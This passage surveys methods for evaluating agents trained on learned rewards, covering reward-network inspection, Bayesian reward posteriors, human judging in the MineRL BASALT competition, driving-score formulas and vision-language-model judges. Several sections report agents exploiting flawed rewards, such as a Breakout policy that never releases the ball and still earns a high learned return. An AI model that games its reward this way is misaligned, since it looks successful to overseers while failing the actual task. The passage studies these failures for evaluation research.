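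Compared with random weights, learned weights reduced the average distance by 73 percent on straight roads and 43 percent on curvy ones. Random weights are a very weak baseline, however. When learning started from expert-tuned weights, the distance fell by only 22 percent on straight roads and 4 percent on curvy ones. The learned rewards therefore at least matched expert tuning by this measure, with less manual work.

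The comparison tests the planner and the reward together. It measures resemblance to one person's driving, so a smoother driver than the demonstrator would get a worse result. Rosbach and colleagues also recorded only static surroundings and switched off the detection of other road users, so the test doesn't cover driving in traffic. In the steering study, this method would have required a recording of someone keeping to the designated lane, which the instructor reportedly couldn't do.

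### Looking for what the reward responds to

Inspection requires neither a reference reward nor a human drive. Michaud and colleagues used three techniques to find out which parts of an image affect a learned reward. A saliency map shows how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. An occlusion map shows how much it changes when a region is blurred. The researchers used these maps to guess what the network had learned, then tested the guess with images altered by hand.

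In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid and earned 1 point for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The network received the images before and after each move and learned from correct reward values. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image, although applying the correct rule requires the first image to locate the goal. The researchers guessed that the network was rewarding the absence of a visible goal, since the agent hides the block by standing on it.

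The altered images supported this guess. When the researchers removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of them, the reward was close to 0. With many goals, the reward was strongly negative.

They found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network's reward depended mostly on the score display. The digits change at the moment the player earns a point, so the network could detect points from the digits alone. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the display changes one step too late to help, and the network's reward depended on the ball instead. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem in their Atari experiments by blacking out the score.

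The researchers could not predict how such faults would affect a trained agent. In a new grid with two goals, the faulty reward gave very different values from the true one but still trained an agent that did almost as well. The Atari results are also hard to predict from the maps:

| Game | True score, trained on true reward | True score, trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
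| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Breakout reward looked sensible, but compared with training on the true reward, it did no better than the Seaquest reward. When the researchers hid the display that the Seaquest reward relied on, the agent trained on that reward scored lower, but its score fell less than that of the agent trained on the true reward. The results include no measure of spread, so small differences may be due to chance.

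Michaud and colleagues explain that these techniques treat every change in output as important. Doubling all the rewards changes every output but no decision, while a slight change that swaps the best and second-best states can change an agent's whole plan. But a fault that is harmless in training can still distort a score. The faulty network gives about 1 for reaching the goal on the grid with one goal and about 0 on the grid with two, so an evaluator who compared scores across the grids would think a good agent had failed.

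The same techniques could be used on the steering network. An inspector could blur the lane markings and then the roadside barrier in a set of frames. If only blurring the barrier changed the network's output, the network would probably have learned distance from the barrier instead of lane position. But finding no fault would be weak evidence that none exists, and Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could create a false sense of security.

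### A range of returns instead of one

Many rewards can fit the same human comparisons, and a single learned reward does not show how much their scores for an agent differ. Bayesian reward learning keeps a distribution over rewards, called the posterior, which gives more weight to rewards that make the observed preferences more probable. Brown and Niekum (2019) made this practical for Atari games in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*.

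They trained an ordinary reward network on 12 ranked demonstrations, then froze everything except its last layer. This left 65 fixed features of the screen, each with an adjustable weight. A sampling program repeatedly made small random changes to the weights. It kept a change that made the preferences more probable, and sometimes kept one that didn't. This produced 100,000 sampled rewards in about five minutes on a laptop.

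Scoring a policy is then simple, because its return under each reward is a weighted sum of its feature totals. Suppose a drive has 800 frames in the lane and 50 jerks of the wheel. Its return is 715 under a reward with weights of 0.9 and −0.1, and 375 under one with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. With 100,000 sampled rewards, an evaluator can report the mean return and a cautious figure such as the 5th percentile, which 95 percent of the sampled returns exceed.

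The researchers tested this in Breakout on four policies, A to D, taken from successive stages of training on the real score. They also tested a policy that never releases the ball.

| Policy | Mean return | 5th percentile | Average length in steps | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.7 | 214 | 2.2 |
| B | 7.4 | 3.6 | 630 | 16.6 |
| C | 12.4 | 7.5 | 835 | 26.7 |
| D | 21.5 | 11.6 | 1,071 | 43.8 |
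| Never releases the ball | 6,256 | −134.9 | 99,994 | 0 |

Both the mean and the 5th percentile rank A to D correctly, but so does game length. Brown and Niekum point out that a reward with a small positive value at every step would give long games high scores whatever the player did. Ranking these four policies correctly is therefore weak evidence that the posterior captured skill at Breakout.

The policy that never releases the ball has by far the highest mean return but a true score of 0. Dividing by length wouldn't help, because the policy also has a high average per step, 0.063 compared with 0.020 for policy D. However, its 5th percentile is the lowest of all, so the policy is correctly identified as a risk when judged by this more cautious figure.

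The more cautious figure, the 5th percentile, was less reliable in other games. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent with the highest true score, 569.7, had the lowest 5th percentile of the six agents tested. The mean return ranked the six correctly except for swapping the two weakest. Without the true scores, an evaluator would not have known to trust the mean in Enduro and the 5th percentile in Breakout.

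### Errors that every sampled reward shares

In the shooting game Beam Rider, both figures ranked two agents in the wrong order. An agent trained on the average of the sampled rewards had a higher mean return than policy D and a higher 5th percentile (61.2 compared with 9.6), but its true score was only 879, while policy D scored 2,619. The posterior assigned high confidence to the wrong agent, probably because that agent had exploited something that nearly all the sampled rewards had in common.

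A posterior measures disagreement among the rewards that the model allows. Brown and Niekum sampled different weights, but every reward used the same 65 features, which they suspect had overfitted the rankings of the demonstrations. If the features miss something important, no choice of weights can restore it. If a feature tracks something incidental, as in the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, the demonstrations may contain no evidence against using it. All the sampled rewards also depend on the same preferences and on the assumption that people compare sums of rewards.

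Suppose no feature of a driving network distinguishes the paved shoulder from the designated lane. Every sampled reward then values the two equally, so the late agent in the earlier shoulder example would get a high return from all of them, despite its reference return of 0. The range of returns could be very narrow, and further comparisons would narrow it without bringing it closer to 0. To correct the error, the evaluator would have to retrain the features on frames that show the difference.

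## Measuring driving and game skill without the training reward

An evaluator can also score agents without using the learned reward. People or models can compare the agents' play directly, or a formula can combine countable quantities such as collisions and distance covered. An agent then cannot raise its score by exploiting the reward network used to train it. These methods still rely on somebody's idea of good play, but that idea is often easier to inspect than the weights of a neural network.

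### Minecraft tasks without a reward

In the MineRL BASALT competition, teams develop agents for the building game Minecraft that find a cave, build and photograph a waterfall, put a pair of farm animals in a pen, or build a house in the style of a village. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers deliberately designed tasks without a reward function. For example, a program can check whether water is flowing but not whether the waterfall is beautiful.

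*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the first competition ranked its agents. For each match, the organisers chose two agents, a task and a starting world, and showed a contractor one video of each agent. The contractor read the task description given to the teams and decided which agent had done better.

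The organisers turned these decisions into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006. It describes an agent's skill by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In any one match, the agent performs somewhat above or below its skill, and β is the standard deviation of that variation. Ignoring draws, the probability that agent A beats agent B is

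Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was unexpected, and σ shrinks as evidence accumulates. In the 2021 competition, σ was typically about 0.7. If two agents are one point apart, the difference between their ratings then has a standard deviation of about 1, so there is roughly one chance in six that the lower-rated agent is really the better one.

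The organisers normalised each team's score on each of the four tasks, then averaged the results. To normalise a score, they subtracted the task's average score and divided by the standard deviation or 1, whichever was larger. The minimum of 1 stops tiny differences from deciding the result on a task where every agent performs about the same. The top three teams finished at 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues concede that a second evaluation might have ordered them differently.

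The winner, KAIROS, scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and close to zero on everything else. Without that task, it would have come fourth. Human judges decided which waterfalls were better, but the organisers chose to make the task worth a quarter of the total score.

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, shows why it helps to keep the learned reward out of the evaluation. The team labelled clips by rule instead of asking people, for example by always ranking human demonstrations above the agent's clips and later clips above earlier ones. The reward network it trained on these labels predicted the preferred clip with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks. Training on this reward did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left that agent out of its final submission.

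### How far to trust the human ranking

The 2022 competition replaced the small group of contractors with 65 online workers. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,049 valid comparisons after the organisers rejected 417 poor ones. The workers had to pass a test on Minecraft and justify each choice in writing. The organisers also included two human experts, an agent that acted at random and a baseline agent that imitated demonstrations. The table shows their normalised scores and those of the top two teams.

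| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

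On every task, both humans finished above all the agents and the random agent came last, so the judges could recognise large differences in skill. This is weaker evidence that they could recognise small ones, such as UniTeam's lead over the baseline on the animal pen.

The retrospective doesn't report how often two judges of the same pair agreed, which would be the most useful evidence on this point. It does report that draws fell from 80 percent of answers in 2021 to between 28 and 44 percent in 2022, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues welcome this as a sign of more informative answers but note that the change of judges may explain it. A low draw rate is also weak evidence that judges agree, because a judge can avoid draws by guessing.

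The ranking measures what an agent achieves, regardless of method. GoUp built its houses with hand-written sequences of actions, which is legitimate but provides little insight into learning from human feedback. The organisers awarded separate prizes for interesting research. The ratings are also meaningful only within the group of agents compared, so a score of 0.73 in 2022 doesn't indicate a better agent than 0.67 in 2021.

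A single ranking can also hide what an agent is bad at. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the dataset of these judgements, includes answers to more specific questions about each pair. GoUp came closer than the other agents to the humans' rate of making waterfalls, but its choice of location and its photographs were much worse. Each judge privately decides how much a bad photograph matters, and the overall rating averages those decisions.

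These judgements took 273 hours and cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per comparison. That is far more than it costs to score another drive with a reward network, but it is affordable for a final test. Ranking the three steering agents in the *Assetto Corsa* study with 50 comparisons per pair would cost about $730. If judges preferred one agent 70 percent of the time, 50 comparisons would normally be enough to show the preference was real.

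Too few comparisons can make the ranking useless. In 2021, the provisional public leaderboard had a completely different order from the final one, and Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of evaluations. Developers therefore can't easily use human judgement to check every small change to an agent. BEDD lets them compare a new agent with stored videos of 17 others, but Milani and colleagues still require people to make the final judgements.

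Evaluation by judges relies on a version of Hilleli and El-Yaniv's assumption, namely that the judges' preferences reflect good play. This version is safer than the original because the judges watch the finished agents and can mark down any strange tricks.

### A formula for driving

Driving researchers more often combine several measurements into one score. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, use the driving score from the public leaderboard of CARLA, an open driving simulator:

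driving score = route completion × p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

Here n₁ is the number of infractions of the first type, such as collisions, and p₁ is the penalty factor for each one. Other types include speeding and lane violations. The score covers more than the accident count in *Assetto Corsa*, because a car that avoids every collision by standing still gets zero.

Suppose a collision multiplies the score by 0.6 and a lane violation multiplies it by 0.9. A driver who completes the route with one collision and two lane violations scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.9² = 48.6. Another driver covers only 45 percent of the route but commits no infractions, and scores 45. If the collision factor were 0.5, the first driver would score 40.5 and rank second. The ranking changes even though the driving does not, because it depends on how much distance the designer thinks a collision is worth.

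Multiplication can also reward giving up. Suppose a bad driver hits another car at the end of each quarter of the route.

| Share of route completed | Collisions | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 3 | 16.2 |
| 100% | 4 | 13.0 |

The driver gets the best score by stopping halfway. This is sensible if the aim is to limit damage, but it means a higher score doesn't always indicate a more skilful driver. Reporting route completion and infractions separately would clearly distinguish stopping early from driving well.

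The assumption that the score reflects good driving therefore remains, now in the penalty factors. An evaluator can at least read those factors, change them and recompute the ranking. The choice of factors hardly matters if the same driver wins under every reasonable set.

Counting separate quantities does not guarantee a test independent of the training reward. Surmann and colleagues trained an agent that can change its driving style according to weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. Its mean acceleration increased with the weight on aggressiveness, but the aggressiveness reward itself rewards acceleration, so this result mainly shows that the training worked. Establishing that a passenger would find the driving aggressive would require passengers' ratings.

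### When human drivers lose marks

A more detailed formula is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS, which scores planned paths in recorded traffic scenes. The planner proposes about four seconds of driving, but it doesn't control the recorded cars and they don't react to it. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, give the formula as

EPDMS = product of four penalty scores × weighted average of five quality scores.

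The penalty scores cover collisions, traffic lights, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The quality scores cover progress, lane-keeping, time to collision and two kinds of comfort. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 on any penalty makes the total zero.

Song and colleagues scored trained human drivers and found an average of 0.92 on one set of scenes and 0.90 on another. Human mistakes could explain a score below 1 without any fault in the formula, but when the researchers inspected low-scoring scenes, they often found good reasons for the driver's choice. The lane-keeping score drops to zero if the car is more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even if the driver has moved over to pass a stopped vehicle.

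For example, suppose all five quality scores have equal weight. A driver who moves over to pass the stopped vehicle gets 0 for lane-keeping and 1 for everything else, for a total of 0.8. A driver who stays behind it and makes half the possible progress gets 0.9.

To find out how often such rankings go wrong, Song and colleagues paired human drivers' paths with paths from a fixed library, using scenes where the drivers had low scores for lane-keeping or progress. The paper's main author chose the better path in 1,166 test pairs, and EPDMS agreed with 41.4 percent of these choices.

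This figure is weak evidence of how EPDMS performs on ordinary driving, because the way the pairs were selected made disagreement likely. In 503 pairs, the human path differed from the other only in making less progress, so EPDMS automatically favoured the other path. The annotator preferred the human path in 304 of these pairs, so EPDMS agreed with the annotator in the remaining 199, or 40 percent. The study shows that fixed rules can misjudge sensible driving, but measuring how often they do would require a random sample of scenes.

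### Rating the possible paths in advance

Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, uses human ratings more directly. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 recorded segments of unusual situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. At selected moments, expert raters scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and the researchers ensured that at least one scored above 6. The Rater Feedback Score measures how closely a planner's path matches the rated ones.

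This avoids the problems of two other kinds of measure. Measuring the distance from a recorded human drive, as Rosbach and colleagues did, penalises other reasonable responses. EPDMS and similar formulas need the positions and movements of everything nearby, which are hard to annotate for a flock of birds. These formulas also penalise leaving the road, although a driver may have to do so in an emergency.

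People rate the paths in advance, so an evaluator can score a new planner without asking them again. However, nobody has judged the planner's own path. If it closely follows a path rated 8, a score of 8 is reasonable, but if it is unlike all three rated paths, no existing rating clearly applies. Song and colleagues also criticise the cost of the ratings and the lack of a public rubric, which makes it unclear what separates a 7 from an 8.

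*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists recent results on Waymo's hidden test, including scores of 7.84 and 7.856 for two methods. A gap of 0.016 on a ten-point scale is hard to interpret without knowing how much two raters would differ. The final score is the mean over eleven scene categories, so a scene in a category of 20 counts ten times as much as one in a category of 200. This weighting is another judgement about what matters, though it may be right if the rare category is dangerous.

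The ratings can also be used for training. The same paper trains on 120 of the 478 rated validation frames and keeps the other 358 for comparing controllers, while Waymo scores the hidden test. This separation prevents controllers from being scored on the same ratings they were trained on, but it doesn't protect against a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for too much braking.

### Asking a model to judge

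A vision-language model can compare drives much more cheaply than people can. Song and colleagues trained one, also called DriveCritic, on pairs like those in their test. It received camera images, a map showing both paths, the car's current motion and its EPDMS scores for lane-keeping and progress. It agreed with the human annotator on 76.0 percent of the test pairs, compared with 55.2 percent for GPT-5 without extra training.

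The model did improve on this test, but always choosing the human driver's path would have matched the annotator on 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78 percent. The model's input didn't identify the human's path, but the model could have learned to recognise human driving, because the researchers labelled more than half of the training pairs by assuming that the human path was better. The test therefore can't easily distinguish a model that understands the situation from one that recognises how people steer.

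The order of the paths also affected the model, which made the same choice in only 81.8 percent of pairs when the researchers swapped the two, although its overall accuracy barely changed. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking in both orders and treating contradictory answers as a draw. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one annotator and did not measure agreement between people, so a score of 100 percent would only have meant that the model always agreed with that person.

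The *Gran Turismo* work by Ma and colleagues, introduced earlier, provides the missing comparison between a model and several people. They searched for fast but sporting agents without a numerical measure of success. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions and a filter kept five. They trained an agent on each of the five and had a vision-language model compare all ten pairs of agents. A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into a ranking, and a person wrote feedback on the winner for the next round.

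The judge received up to three minutes of video, not whole races, split into 15-second clips. It also received data from the game, and it wrote a description of each pair of clips. A language model then read all the descriptions and chose the better agent. To test the choices, ten people who knew the game judged pairs from ten randomly selected rounds.

| Judge | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|
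| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with video and game data | 74.1% |
| Model with game data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, so the full system comes close to a person. But most of its success seems to come from the game data. With video alone, its agreement is 63 percent, less than halfway from guessing to the human level, even though the people also judged from video alone. The video-only figure is more relevant for a game like *Assetto Corsa*, where the evaluator has only the screen.

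A very good judge could exceed the human agreement rate, which Ma and colleagues call an upper bound for the model. Suppose each person independently gives the majority's answer with probability q. Two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.785 when q is about 0.88. A judge that always gave the majority's answer would agree with individual people about 88 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, the model gives the majority's answer in about 82 percent of cases. These estimates are rough because the test had at most 100 different pairs.

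### Did the judge's choices produce better racers?

For the final test, Ma and colleagues again used measures they could count. Each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They recorded its finishing position, but ranked the agent last if it spent too long touching other cars or off the track. They set the limits at the worst values among five versions of GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, so those versions passed by definition.

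| | Model selects, human feedback | One reward per round, human feedback | Model selects, no human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Agents that placed better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The best agent from the full system averaged 243 metres from the leading car, compared with 318 for GT Sophy. This shows that the method can find excellent racers without using race results to guide the search.

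It is less clear that the judge caused the difference. Ma and colleagues note that if the judge chose at random, the system would effectively be the same as one that generates a single reward per round. Comparing the first two columns is therefore a rough test of the judge, but a difference of two agents out of ten could easily be chance. Human feedback had a much larger effect. Without it, seven of the ten agents broke the limits on contact or leaving the track, even though the same type of model still selected them.

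The filter probably contributed little. It used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to keep the rewards that best matched the judge's earlier choices, but the coefficient needed around 100 comparisons to predict later choices clearly better than chance, and each run collected only 40. More comparisons would have made the filter better at predicting the model's preferences, but this would help only to the extent that those preferences matched people's.

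The search therefore relies on the original assumption again, because it uses the model's preferences as a measure of good racing. The final race test makes this much less worrying, because an agent can't win places or reduce its contact time just by satisfying those preferences. Ma and colleagues had no such test for two further tasks, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. They judged those agents by eye and say they can't comment on how close the results are to the best possible.

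### Milestones, and the conditions of a test

Designers of a new game task can sometimes build a measure of skill into it. Alongside its open-ended tasks, the 2022 BASALT competition had an introductory task of making a diamond shovel. The agent earned reward for each new stage, such as obtaining the next material it needed, so a failed attempt could still show progress. Such a measure takes little computation, is easy to check, and avoids the problem with NetHack's score, which can grow without much progress towards winning.

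However, the result is hard to interpret because the organisers ran each agent 20 times and kept only its highest score. An agent that reaches a stage in 20 percent of attempts has a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of reaching it at least once in 20, so it will usually get the same credit for that stage as an agent that reaches it every time. The organisers chose the maximum because the task was meant to introduce newcomers to the competition. The average would measure skill better, and the share of attempts that reached each stage would be better still.

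Two agents can also get the same score under very different conditions. BEDD reports that many developers claimed to have solved the earlier task of obtaining a diamond, but often they had given the agent the full state of the game instead of the picture on the screen, heavily restricted its actions or simplified the game. These may be sensible engineering choices, but they make the task easier. The BASALT rules therefore require agents to use only the screen and forbid changes to the game. They allow restrictions on actions only if every agent in the comparison has them. The rules also include the numbers that generate the worlds for the final test, so the comparison is fair only if developers don't train their agents on those worlds.
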